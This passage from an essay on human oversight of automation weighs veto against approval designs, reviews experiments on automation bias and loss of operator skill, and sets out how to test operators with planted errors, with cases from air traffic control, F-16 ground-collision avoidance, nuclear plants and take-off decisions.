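A controller who waits for more evidence improves *d* and *f* in the formula but reduces *n*. She also has trouble learning from experience how long to wait. If she steps in early and nothing happens, she cannot tell whether she prevented a collision or refused a good plan. Records of past vetoes are therefore a poor source for estimating *f*.

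Dekker and Woods argued that an alarm does not remove the problem, because someone still has to set its threshold, and it usually sounds too early or too late. They preferred a machine that keeps showing the person how hard it is working to stay on target, so that she could look into a growing problem before it became urgent. For the Countdown, this might mean showing the controller a conflict while the tool is still comparing possible turns, instead of first showing her a finished turn with 20 seconds left. She would do some of her checking before the countdown began, which would raise *n* without delaying the action.

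### Approval by habit

A familiar objection to approval is that people stop reading what they approve. In the formula, *d* then falls towards zero. So do the other human terms, because a reviewer who approves everything never refuses a right action and spends almost no time. If each automatic approval costs 2, the average cost in the illustration is 1,002. The organisation still bears nearly the full cost of the machine's errors, and its records show that a person approved each one. If engineers test the software less thoroughly because a person signs off on its actions, *p* rises.

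Even careful people miss errors. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems* (Olson and Sarter, 2001), 30 Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances. Every descent contained a conflict, either because the clearance had incompatible goals or because the aircraft's automation carried it out inappropriately. The pilots often failed to notice the conflict and let the automation proceed, especially under time pressure. They did worst on conflicts caused by how the automation carried out the clearance, and were most likely to miss these when it did more than they expected.

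This suggests that *d* should have separate values for the decision and for its execution. A pilot can judge whether a proposed descent is sensible, but she is much less likely to catch a side effect that the proposal does not show, and approving the descent also approves the side effect. The designer can help by showing everything that will change, such as the new speed as well as the new height. Olson and Sarter attribute the misses partly to poor feedback from the system and partly to the pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do next.

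Habit also makes better machines harder to supervise. In the illustration, a machine that makes a tenth as many errors needs a reviewer with a *d* above 25% instead of 2.5%, but step 4 of the original argument implies that a reviewer's *d* falls as she sees fewer errors. At some point the designer should drop the approval step or find a way to keep the reviewer alert. Finding that point requires a test with real reviewers.

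Adding a reviewer can also change the best setting for the machine. *Systems with Human Monitors* analyses an automatic monitor that alerts a person, who then confirms or rejects its finding. Designers usually set such a monitor to give the best balance of detections and false alarms on its own, but the paper found that this setting is not the best for the monitor and the person together. So if the Countdown's designer switches it from veto to approval, he should also reconsider how readily it proposes a turn.

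### Mistakes that people add

The formula so far includes only one kind of human error, the wrongful refusal. When the person also carries out the action, she can be right to approve it and then make a mistake carrying it out.

In December 2024 the control centre at Gander, in Canada, began sending some route changes by data link to aircraft over the North Atlantic. The FAA's *Failure to Promptly/Correctly Load Controller-Pilot Data Link Communications (CPDLC) Route Uplinks*, a notice from January 2026, reports that some crews accepted a new route but loaded it late or incorrectly. Crews also mistook a clearance to a point along a new route for permission to fly straight there, or thought a message containing a new route meant their original plan still applied.

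About five minutes after a crew accepts a route change, the Gander control centre asks it to confirm its route, which gives the centre one more chance to catch a mistake. Some crews answered before they had loaded the whole new route, which set off alerts that took up controllers' time and could distract them from more important work. In May 2025 Gander's domestic controllers went back to giving route changes by voice, and that October the centre said it planned to resume sending them by data link.

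Equipment can cause the same problem. According to L3Harris' *Data Comm Program Monthly Operators Newsletter* (2026), some aircraft can receive a change to only their arrival route, displayed with a LOAD button that does not load it. The pilots have to enter the arrival themselves. A pilot who presses the button and does nothing more has approved a route that is not in the flight computer.

To account for such mistakes, let *e* be the chance that a person spoils a right action while carrying it out, and suppose a spoiled action costs as much as a wrong one. Approval then costs an extra (1 − *p*)*eC*. If the reviewer who catches 60% of errors spoils one right action in 2,000, that adds about 500 and brings the total from 425 to about 925. Although she makes half as many errors as the machine, they cancel most of the benefit of having her check it.

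This is a good reason to keep approval but automate the execution after it, as the LOAD button normally does. NAV CANADA's guidance recommends loading rather than typing to reduce data entry errors. It also notes that several airlines tell crews to load, review and activate a route before accepting it, because some crews had accepted a clearance and then forgotten to carry it out. With this order, a crew that forgets has not yet accepted the clearance, and the missing reply alerts the controller.

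None of this shows that the machine should act alone. People's mistakes are a reason to compare the two arrangements using realistic figures for both, as Sheridan and Parasuraman did.

### The work of reviewing

Approval also adds work, which raises *w*. Each review takes little time, but many small reviews can crowd out other tasks and make the reviewer less careful, so a higher *w* tends to lower *d*.

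Suppose a control room handles 1,000 automatic actions in a shift. For 900 of them an error would cost 10,000, and for the other 100 it would cost 1,000,000. The remaining figures are the same as before.

| What the reviewer must approve | Share of errors caught | Saving per shift, compared with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 100 high-cost actions | 60% | about 57,500 |
| All 1,000 actions | 60% | about 40,400 |
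| All 1,000 actions | 10%, because of the extra work | a loss of about 14,100 |

Asking her to approve every action wastes money even if she stays alert. If the extra requests make her less attentive, the approval step costs more than it saves overall, and its saving on the 100 high-cost actions falls from about 57,500 to about 7,500. The Council's distinction between handing over an aircraft and sending it an instruction is a practical way to sort actions, and software agents that ask permission for every command need a similar rule.

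A designer can also reduce the work by letting one approval cover several actions, as the operator of the undersea arm did when he started the nut program. For ten related actions that each have an error cost of 10,000, the earlier example showed that reviewing them one at a time is never worthwhile. If a reviewer can check all ten as a single plan at a cost of 20, the total cost per plan is about 100 when the machine acts alone and about 65 when a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors must approve it.

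Approving a plan in advance catches only the errors that are visible in the plan. If the machine takes a bad step along the way, the person who approved the plan can catch it only if she is still watching and can stop the machine.

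## Testing whether people notice a wrong action and can take over

An approval step works only if the reviewer notices wrong actions, and a veto or takeover also requires her to act in time. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation makes people worse at these tasks. Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate, which usually leaves the operator to watch the machine and take over when it can't handle a situation.

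People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods. Manual skill fades without use, so an operator who once made a few smooth adjustments may start to overshoot and have to correct. Knowledge of the process also fades. An operator who has been controlling a process by hand already knows its current state, but one who takes over suddenly has to work it out first. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual despite having had less practice.

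Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automation might need the greatest investment in operator training. She also warned that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had learned to do the job by hand, and that their successors would not have that experience. She argued from psychology and industrial experience, not from an experiment. To test her argument, researchers have to measure how often people miss a wrong machine action and how well they do the job after taking over.

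### Missing what the machine misses

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people doing the same job with and without an automated aid. Eighty students followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Over eight short sessions, 100 events required a button press. Half the students had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six.

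Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although they knew that the gauges and map were always right and the aid was not. They still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84, because the aid was usually right.

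The students who used the aid guessed, on average, that it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. They relied on it even though they underestimated it, so too much trust is not an obvious explanation.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) summarises a 2001 experiment in which Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder found a similar pattern among airline pilots. The pilots had to deal with ice on either the wings or the tailplane, which call for different responses. One aid only identified where the ice was, while another also recommended what to do.

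When accurate, both aids led to more correct responses than flying without help. When the aids were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and they did worst with the one that recommended an action. They often followed its recommendation even though it contradicted how they could feel the aircraft behaving.

These are strong reasons to expect a reviewer to approve some bad actions. But in both experiments a person carried out the action, so neither can show what happens when a machine does it.

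### When the machine carries out the plan

Manzey and colleagues separated recommending an action from executing it. In their first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. Valves leaked or stuck, and sensors failed. Each student had to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep the affected system stable by hand for the minute the repair took.

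Four groups of 14 students took part. The first had no aid. The second had an aid that named the fault. The third group's aid also listed the necessary actions, which the student then carried out. The fourth group's aid carried out those actions itself once the student confirmed the plan.

Everyone worked by hand for the first 40 minutes. The aids then helped for three 40-minute blocks, and everyone worked by hand again in the last block. The aids diagnosed 18 faults correctly before misdiagnosing the next one. The experimenters had warned the students that this could happen and told them to check.

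| | Aid names the fault | Aid also recommends actions | Aid also executes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to identify a fault | 28.3 seconds | 28.5 seconds | 20.9 seconds |
| Average time with oxygen out of range | 142.5 seconds | 137.6 seconds | 103.1 seconds |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control in the last block, compared with the first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

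In the group without an aid, 13 of the 14 students identified the same fault correctly. Having an aid therefore made students much less likely to catch the error, but the experiment detected no difference between the kinds of aid. This is only weak evidence that the kind of aid doesn't matter, because with 5 students out of 14, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

The last row fits Bainbridge's argument. Two of the aided groups kept practising manual control during the middle of the experiment and improved, while the group whose aid did the work for them got slightly worse. But the effect was only narrowly significant at the usual 5% level, after the researchers had merged the other two aided groups, and they described the evidence as weak. They also found no corresponding loss in the ability to diagnose faults by hand.

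Of the 18 students who followed the aid's wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. But they spent less time on each one than the students who caught the error, who slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. A test designer who relied on a log of opened screens would have counted these 11 as careful.

The execution aid still waited for confirmation, so the experiment did not test a machine that acts without asking. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002), with essentially the same task, that came closer to testing this. It compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the person vetoed them. People using the second aid spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the automation later failed completely.

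Bainbridge's argument would predict the opposite. A countdown may make people check harder because they know something is about to happen. But the veto came with a fixed time interval, so time pressure differed between the groups, and people also improved a lot with practice during the experiment. Manzey and colleagues thought both factors made the result hard to interpret.

### Looking only for what one expects

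Pilots in Olson and Sarter's experiment on approval were worst at catching conflicts in which the automation did more than they expected. Olson (2001) explains in *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* that pilots in highly automated cockpits have largely stopped scanning all their instruments. Instead, they check particular displays to confirm that the aircraft is doing what they expect, so they are unlikely to notice an extra action shown elsewhere.

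In some flight computers, changing the landing runway also deletes all the height restrictions on the route, because they may no longer apply. Pilots who don't expect the deletion often fail to check for it. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page with the necessary information still missed an error, because the page was full of similar-looking numbers.

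Olson (1999), in *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, found that pilots with high trust in air traffic control detected fewer conflicts, but that low trust in the automation also went with poor detection. As with Skitka's students, being suspicious of a machine did not make people good at catching its mistakes, so telling reviewers to be sceptical is unlikely to be enough.

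People can also notice a problem without being able to fix it, and a test that records only whether they noticed would still pass them. In April 1994 an Airbus A300 was approaching Nagoya, in Japan, when the copilot accidentally switched on the mode that makes the aircraft climb away from an abandoned landing. The pilots kept trying to land while the autopilot adjusted the tail to raise the nose. They knew the aircraft was hard to control but could not work out why. It pitched up almost vertically, stalled and crashed, killing 264 people.

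### Pooling the experiments

The 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments mattered so much to the field because single experiments of this size rarely settle anything. Few of the experiments had reported effect sizes in a usable form, so the meta-analysis used rankings.

For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated. They then ranked them by how well people did, treating two conditions as tied if the difference between them was not statistically significant. Finally, they compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. It is based on every pair of conditions, and is positive if people usually did better in the more automated condition and negative if they usually did worse.

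The experiment by Manzey and colleagues shows how this works. It compared three kinds of aid, which gives three pairs. When participants had to return to manual control without the aid, the execution group did worse than each of the other two groups, which tied. More automation therefore went with worse performance in two pairs, and the third was a tie. With the standard correction for ties, tau is −2/√(3 × 2), or about −0.82. A slight loss of skill produces a strong correlation because tau depends on the order of the results, not their size.

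Averaged across the experiments, the correlations were as follows:

| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation | *p* (one-tailed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Manual performance after it failed | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

Researchers call this pattern the *lumberjack effect*, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls. The result in the first row is solid, but the other two are much less certain because the tests were one-tailed, which means they looked for an effect only in the predicted direction. Two-tailed tests would double the *p* values to 0.062 and 0.098, both above the usual 5% threshold. Five of the nine experiments on manual performance found the predicted harm. Five of the eleven on situation awareness also found it, but two others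 found an improvement.

The meta-analysis also suggested that the harm appears mainly when automation moves from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that included this shift, the average correlation between the degree of automation and manual performance after a failure was −0.90.

But only two of those six had measured manual performance after a failure, and Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch had run both. In the one described above, students whose aid recommended actions did as well afterwards as those whose aid only named the fault. Students did worse only when the aid also executed the actions. The icing experiment is better evidence that recommending actions is risky, but it showed pilots tending to follow bad advice rather than losing manual skill.

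Very little of this evidence isolates action implementation. Most of the 18 experiments changed how much the machine analysed or decided, or changed several functions at once. Arathi Sethumadhavan's 2009 air traffic control experiment compared automation of each of the four functions. The meta-analysis gives it a correlation of −0.913 between degree of automation and situation awareness, one of the strongest in the set. That correlation covers the whole range from gathering information to acting, so it can't show how much of the loss of awareness came from automating the action itself. The evidence on how automating execution alone affects people consists of one small student experiment with a weak result and one veto experiment with a result in the opposite direction.

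### The dispute over expert operators

Jamieson and Skraaning did not find the lumberjack effect when they tested licensed nuclear crews. Situation awareness instead rose with the degree of automation, and they found no effect on workload or on how crews handled the failure. Wickens and colleagues objected to the small sample, the missing measure of routine performance and the choice of failure. They also criticised the measure of situation awareness, which was a questionnaire about how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open.

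This criticism seems fair, because rating a reading's importance draws more on general knowledge of the plant than on awareness of its current state. Wickens and colleagues were also right that a study arguing for no effect has to show that it could have detected one.

Their objection that the failure was in a valve rather than the software matters less to a designer. As they suggest, working software might well make people better at managing a stuck valve. But people who supervise automation have to deal with both kinds of failure, so a test should include both.

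Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, had already defended the questionnaire by noting that it picked up differences between scenarios in other work at the same laboratory. Their slides also describe an experiment with automated procedures in a French nuclear simulator that did measure routine performance. More automation made routine work more efficient and had no detectable effect on handling failures, situation awareness or workload. But the participants were mostly engineers, worked alone instead of in crews, and did not have to use the automated procedures.

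Another of their studies, from 2009, is more relevant to automation that acts on its own. Automation carried out the control tasks needed to take a simulated reactor from a cold start to half power, and the operators helped when something failed. The researchers searched performance data, video and interviews for moments when a crew had fallen out of the loop. They found 17 probable cases, had experts examine them, and concluded that the expected decline in performance had not occurred. However, the experiment did not vary the level of automation, so it had no crews working by hand for comparison.

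Expert crews may well cope better than students because they have years of practice, work in teams, and train for failures. But none of these studies shows that expert crews cope equally well at every degree of automation, so a designer still has to test the people who will use the system.

### Attention on the road

The evidence on driving comes from far more people, though it is mostly about attention. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, pooled 41 studies (19 on real roads and 22 in simulators) with 1,482 participants. In partly automated driving, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch constantly and be ready to take control.

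Drivers' mental workload did not differ between manual and partly automated driving, but they were more likely to look away from the road and do other things when the automation was on. A test that measured only workload would have missed this change in behavior.

Individual studies suggest that a short test with new users can miss the problem. In a 2016 road study by Naujoks and colleagues, drivers with previous experience of the automation did more side tasks when it was on, but drivers in general did not. In a 2021 simulator study by Zhang and colleagues, reactions to a signal slowed under automation only after 40 minutes of driving. However, several studies found no change in where drivers looked.

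Vasta and Biondi left out studies that looked only at takeovers, so their results show that drivers pay less attention but don't measure how much worse drivers are at taking control.

### Planting errors

For example, to test the Countdown, the tool that turns an aircraft unless the controller cancels within 20 seconds, testers should have working controllers use it in a realistic simulator, after the same training they would get before using it with real aircraft. The testers then plant errors among the tool's correct turns.

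The errors need to vary. *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999) distinguishes instructions with a bad goal from good instructions that the automation carries out badly. The first five rows of the table adapt its categories, and the last two add the kinds of failure at issue in the nuclear dispute.

| Kind of error | Example for the Countdown |
|---|---|
| Inappropriate goal | The turn would take the aircraft into closed airspace |
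| Impossible goal | The turn is for an aircraft that has already left the sector |
| The machine does less than expected | The screen shows the turn as sent, but the aircraft never receives it |
| The machine does more than expected | The message also cancels a height restriction |
| The machine acts in an unexpected way | The turn goes to an aircraft with a similar call sign |
| The automation fails | The tool stops detecting conflicts and gives no warning |
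| Something else fails | The tool works, but a pilot does not follow the turn |

The first error should come only after a long run of correct results. Manzey and colleagues used 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, which is short compared with real work. The first error is also the most informative, because people behave differently once they have seen a machine fail. In their second experiment, failures affected people's behaviour more strongly than a record of reliable work did. Testers should therefore report first errors separately from later ones.

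A second group of controllers should handle the same traffic without the tool. Otherwise nobody can tell whether controllers missed an error because of the tool or because the error was hard to spot. In the life-support experiment, comparison with the unaided group showed that the aids caused most of the misses.

The test should also include realistic distractions, such as radio calls, handovers and a colleague with a question. Some errors should arrive at the busiest moments, because the approval calculation depends on how people perform when errors actually occur. Sessions should run well past 40 minutes, and some controllers should have used the tool for weeks beforehand.

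### What to measure

*Detection* is the share of wrong turns that the controller notices. Testers should record whether she noticed each one before it went out, afterwards or not at all. They should also plant some correct turns that look odd and count how often she cancels them, because a controller who cancelled everything would have a perfect detection score. People can look at a reading without taking it in, so testers should ask her what was wrong with a turn rather than rely on a log of the screens she opened.

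*Time to act* runs from when the error first becomes visible to when the controller cancels or corrects it. Testers should report the share of controllers who finish in time, because the average can fall within the limit even when some controllers miss it. If five controllers take 8, 10, 12, 14 and 46 seconds, their average is 18 seconds, which is within the 20-second limit, but one of them has let the turn go out.

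*Quality of recovery* is how well she handles the traffic after stepping in. For the Countdown, this could include how close the aircraft came to each other, whether her correction created a new conflict, and how long traffic took to return to normal. A test of manual skill should also have the tool stop working for the rest of a session. Comparing her performance without the tool to her performance in a session from before she started using it would show whether she had lost skill, as the execution group did in the life-support experiment.

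Testers can also pause the simulation without warning, hide the screen, and ask where each aircraft is heading and which ones the tool has turned. This measures the controller's knowledge of the current situation, which Wickens and colleagues found missing from the nuclear study.

### How many trials are enough

The number of planted errors depends on how precise the answer has to be. If *d* is the share of errors that people catch and *h* is the acceptable margin either side of it, then for 95% confidence the number needed is about

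*n* = 1.96² × *d*(1 − *d*) / *h*²

For a catch rate of around 60% and a margin of 10 percentage points, this gives 3.84 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 93. Other questions need very different numbers:

| What the testers want to know | Planted errors needed |
|---|---|
| Whether people catch more than 25% of errors, if they really catch about 60% | about 14 |
| The catch rate, to within 10 points | about 93 |
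| The catch rate, to within 5 points | about 369 |
| Whether people miss fewer than 1% of errors, if they miss none in the test | about 299 |
| Whether a design with 36% misses is really better than one with 50% | about 184 for each design |

The first row assumes the testers require at least 7 catches out of 14. If people caught only 25% of errors, they would reach that score less than 4% of the time; at 60%, they would reach it about 85% of the time. A small test is enough when the approval calculation only depends on whether *d* is above some modest threshold. The last row shows why 14 students per group were too few to distinguish the three aids in the life-support experiment.

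These numbers hold only if every trial is independent, which means each person can see only one error. Few control centres can spare 93 controllers. Testers can use fewer by showing each controller several errors, but they then need more trials, because some controllers are more careful than others and each one's results tend to be similar. If each person sees *m* errors and the correlation between one person's results is *r*, the testers need 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times as many trials. With three errors each and a correlation of 0.3, that is 1.6 times as many, or about 150 trials from 50 controllers.

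Planted errors are also much more common than real ones. Suppose the Countdown is wrong once in 1,000 turns and a controller sees 200 turns in a shift. Collecting 93 errors would then take 465 shifts in the simulator. Planting one error in every 50 turns would cut this to about 23 shifts, but the controllers would soon learn to expect errors and probably catch more of them than they would at work. A reasonable compromise is to plant errors sparingly, use as many different controllers as possible and assume that controllers would catch a smaller share of errors at work than in the test.

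If the test has to be small, the designer should use the low end of the plausible range for *d* in the approval calculation. With 9 catches out of 14, that is 35% rather than the observed 64%.

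## Acting when there is no time to ask

Parasuraman and colleagues allowed high automation for actions so urgent that a person would not have time to step in. Designers need a test for this exception, since almost any action can seem urgent. They can compare how long the operator has, from the first sign of trouble she can see to the moment harm becomes unavoidable, with how long a slow but competent operator needs to notice the sign, decide what to do and do it. If the operator needs more time than she has, requiring her approval prevents the system from acting in time.

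Harm becomes unavoidable before it occurs. If an aircraft needs four seconds to pull out of a dive, the pilot's last chance to act comes four seconds before it would hit the ground.

As with the Countdown, the share of responses that come in time matters more than the average. Suppose tests of an alarm find a median response of 8 seconds and an average just under 10, with a long tail of slow responses. (The table assumes a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.6.)

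| Time available | Share of responses that come too late |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 35% |
| 15 seconds | 15% |
| 20 seconds | 6% |
| 30 seconds | 1% |

The worse the potential harm, the more the designer should allow for unusually slow responses from operators. Some emergencies also leave the operator unable to respond at all, and tests with healthy volunteers won't include those cases.

### Whether to warn or to act

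Even if a person would be too slow, the machine's own action might be wrong. Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, worked through this problem with a car whose driver has not braked although the car ahead is slowing sharply. A computer could sound a warning or apply the brakes itself. Their model uses these probabilities:

- *a* is the chance that the computer recognises a dangerous situation.
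- *b* is the chance that it recognises that the driver is not braking.
- *k* is the chance that the driver responds properly to a warning.
- *x* is the chance that it sees danger in a safe situation.

A warning prevents the accident with probability *abk*, and automatic braking prevents it with probability *ab*. Braking is at least as likely to prevent the accident because it doesn't depend on the driver. If *a* is 0.98, *b* is 0.99 and *k* is 0.8, the probability is 78% for the warning and 97% for braking.

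In a safe situation where the driver is not braking, the computer intervenes needlessly with probability *xb* in both designs. A needless warning is annoying, but needless braking can cause a rear-end collision. Because danger is rare, needless braking can be more common than correct braking even when *x* is small. Suppose that on a million occasions when the driver is not braking, only 100 are dangerous. If *x* is 0.1%, the computer brakes correctly about 97 times and needlessly about 990 times. *x* has to fall below about 0.01% before needless braking becomes rarer than correct braking.

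Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the computer could reduce *x* by collecting more information and judging the situation as late as possible. The delay makes warnings less useful because it leaves the driver less time to respond, but a machine that acts by itself can wait longer.

The designer could instead let the person switch on the automation when she needs it. In *Adaptive Automation*, Inagaki (2003) quotes William Rouse's objection that someone with enough spare attention to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task without it. The laboratory results Inagaki reviews are mixed. In one experiment, choosing when to use the automation helped people manage their tasks more efficiently. In others, this worked less well when workload changed abruptly, and tired people were less likely to switch the automation on.

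### The last safe moment in an F-16

Fighter pilots can lose consciousness in a hard turn, when the forces drain blood from the brain. They can also lose track of which way is up, or concentrate on a target until it is too late to avoid the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, published by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground.

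The laboratory, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed a system to prevent these crashes. It works in six steps:

1. Satellite and inertial navigation locate the aircraft, and a stored map gives the height of the terrain ahead.
2. The computer predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started to recover now.
3. It compares this path with the highest points of the terrain.
4. As long as the recovery path clears the ground, the computer leaves the controls alone. As the margin runs out, it prompts the pilot to pull up.
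5. If the pilot does not respond, the computer rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.
6. Once the aircraft is on a safe path, the computer returns control to the pilot.

The second step matters because a fast aircraft needs a lot of height to recover. At a steady speed *v* and a dive angle *θ*, a pull-up of this strength uses up a height of roughly

*v*²(1 − cos *θ*) / 4*g*

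where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The factor is 4 rather than 5 because gravity cancels about one unit of the pull. At 652 knots in a 50-degree dive, the recovery takes about 3,400 feet, and each second of delay costs another 840. A pilot 5,000 feet above the ground would have about two seconds to start pulling up, or less if the aircraft also had to roll upright.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* describes a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. His instructor, watching from another jet, radioed him three times to recover. Fighter Sweep, a military aviation blog, puts the fall from 17,000 feet to the ground at about 15 seconds and notes that most blackouts can last far longer. The computer in the student's jet began the recovery at 8,760 feet, and he survived.

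Pilots who pass out sometimes wake up during the recovery, so it can be unclear whether the computer saved them. Popular Science's *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year* reports two cases from 2020 in which the pilots woke up during the automatic pull-up and helped with it. The US Air Force's safety centre concluded that their own actions would have come too late.

The designers gave the system three requirements in order of priority:

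1. *Do no harm.* The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or create a new danger.
2. *Do not interfere.* It must let pilots fly low, use weapons, manoeuvre in combat and fly in close formation.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

Preventing collisions is the lowest-priority requirement, although it is the system's purpose. If the requirements conflict, the designers would accept a missed rescue rather than a system that disrupts normal flying or causes crashes.

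Waiting until the last moment helps the system meet the second requirement. Fighter pilots often fly towards the ground on purpose, and an early recovery would spoil many attacks that they could have completed safely. By the time the computer acts, a pilot who was aware of the ground would normally have started to pull up. Inagaki notes that the computer does not step in if she is already pulling up hard enough. However, late activation leaves less room for errors in the map or the aircraft's position.

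Pilots seem to accept this arrangement. Fighter Sweep's writer interviewed current and former F-16 pilots and found none who disliked the system. The interviews were informal, so they are weak evidence about pilots in general, and they do not show how much late activation contributed to the pilots' acceptance. The pilot can also override the system, which Inagaki places at level 6, but an unconscious pilot cannot use that veto.

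The Air Force had a working version in the early 1990s but halted the programme because of an analysis of accident data. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, found that this analysis had not related accidents to hours flown. His own study found that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all. In effect, he compared the available time with human response time across a whole fleet.

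Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since it entered service in 2014. In December 2026, the head of the company's Israeli division repeated those figures as a minimum when she announced that Israel would install the system in its own F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). AFRL's page lists slightly fewer, at 12 pilots and 11 aircraft.

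### Half an hour in a nuclear control room

Nuclear plants also have protection systems that act without human approval, but these act before the last moment. When certain measurements cross preset limits, the system inserts control rods that stop the chain reaction. A needless shutdown interrupts electricity production and puts some strain on the plant, but it is usually far less dangerous than running a faulty reactor, so designers can set cautious limits and accept some false alarms. A needless pull-up during combat could be much more dangerous for an F-16 pilot than a needless shutdown is for a nuclear plant.

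After the chain reaction stops, the fuel keeps producing heat and needs cooling, so the designer has to decide which later actions can wait for a person. In Britain, *Early initiation of safety systems*, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's guidance for its inspectors, sets a period of about 30 minutes, starting when the instruments show that the plant needs protection. During that period, the safety systems should keep the plant within safe limits without relying on operators to start, adjust or switch off anything.

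The half-hour rule limits what the plant's designers may claim in a safety analysis. It does not require operators to wait, and the guidance also considers actions they may take sooner. If the analysis works only because someone opens a valve after ten minutes, the designer would normally have to automate the valve or change the plant. Most people need far less than half an hour to press a button, but operators may first have to work out what has happened from dozens of alarms.

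Operators can make an emergency worse in its first few minutes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back emergency cooling that had started automatically, and part of the core melted.

The main American standard is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (ANSI/ANS-58.8, 2019), which the society reaffirmed in October 2024. It covers how plants identify, calculate, validate and track the time requirements for manual actions in accidents they must be designed to withstand.

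GlobalSpec's catalogue describes an earlier edition that set minimum times a plant's design had to allow before its safety analysis could count on an operator's action. These minimums helped decide whether an action could be manual or had to be automatic, but they were not estimates of how quickly operators would work. That edition also let designers avoid the need for automation by changing the plant, for example with a larger water tank that might give operators enough time to act by hand.

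Changing an automatic action to a manual one can also involve the regulator. The NRC, which regulates nuclear power in the United States, gives this as an example of a change that calls for a human-factors review if it could significantly affect safety.

Even a well-defined emergency procedure may not have a single best level of automation. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a leak between a reactor's main cooling water and its steam system. The simulation compared levels 5, 6 and 7 for closing off a pipe. Level 6, which gives the operator a limited time to veto, had the shortest expected completion time, but level 7 placed the least mental load on the operator. The operators were also simulated, so the results depend on how well the model represents real ones.

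### An engine failure on the runway

During take-off, a pilot may have only a second or two to decide what to do if an engine fails. At low speed, she should brake. Above V1, the latest speed at which she can take the first action to stop, the aircraft may not have enough runway left, so the standard rule is to take off on the remaining engine or engines and then return to land. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and other conditions.

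According to Inagaki, a pilot near V1 has one or two seconds to recognise an alert, understand the situation, decide whether to stop and, if so, pull back the throttles. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The rule is simple, but she may hesitate because she is unsure what has happened.

Inagaki built a probability model of this decision and compared the expected loss when the pilot had authority with the expected loss when the computer did. He concluded that the pilot should have authority when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should have it when the aircraft is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has failed. Between those speeds, who should have it depends on the situation.

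A simpler invented example shows why the answer changes. Suppose one engine alert in five is false and the computer stops the take-off after every alert below V1. Each needless stop does 10 units of harm. A pilot recognises half of the false alerts and continues the take-off, and she never dismisses a real one. But if she hesitates and starts braking after V1, the aircraft may run off the runway, and the average harm is 1,000 units.

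| Who decides | Average cost per alert |
|---|---|
| The computer | 2 |
| The pilot, if she never brakes too late | 1 |
| The pilot, if she brakes too late once in 1,000 alerts | about 2 |
| The pilot, if she brakes too late once in 50 alerts | about 21 |

The pilot is the better choice far below V1, where a moment's hesitation does little harm and she can recognise false alerts, but close to V1 even rare hesitation outweighs her advantage in recognising them.

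Inagaki also considered leaving the pilot in charge but giving her better information. A conventional display announces an engine failure, which she must interpret as "stop" below V1 and "continue" above it. Inagaki, Takae and Moray found in experiments that displaying "Go" or "Abort" worked better than a conventional display (*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, 1999). But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than with authority shifting between the person and the computer.

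The model covers engine failure, but many take-off decisions involve other problems. OPSGROUP, an organisation for flight operators, notes that engine problems cause fewer than a quarter of the take-offs that pilots abandon at high speed. Other causes include tyre failures, bird strikes and vibration. OPSGROUP also cites the 2017 accident of an MD-83 airliner as a case where stopping above V1 was right. The crew had found that the nose would not lift. A computer that enforced the usual rule would have kept them accelerating in an aircraft that could not fly. Inagaki's result therefore supports giving a computer authority over engine failures close to V1, but it is much less clear that it supports giving a computer the whole take-off decision.

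### Advice that two crews must follow

When two airliners are on course to collide, their collision-avoidance systems communicate and choose compatible manoeuvres, such as a climb for one and a descent for the other. The pilots then normally fly these manoeuvres by hand.

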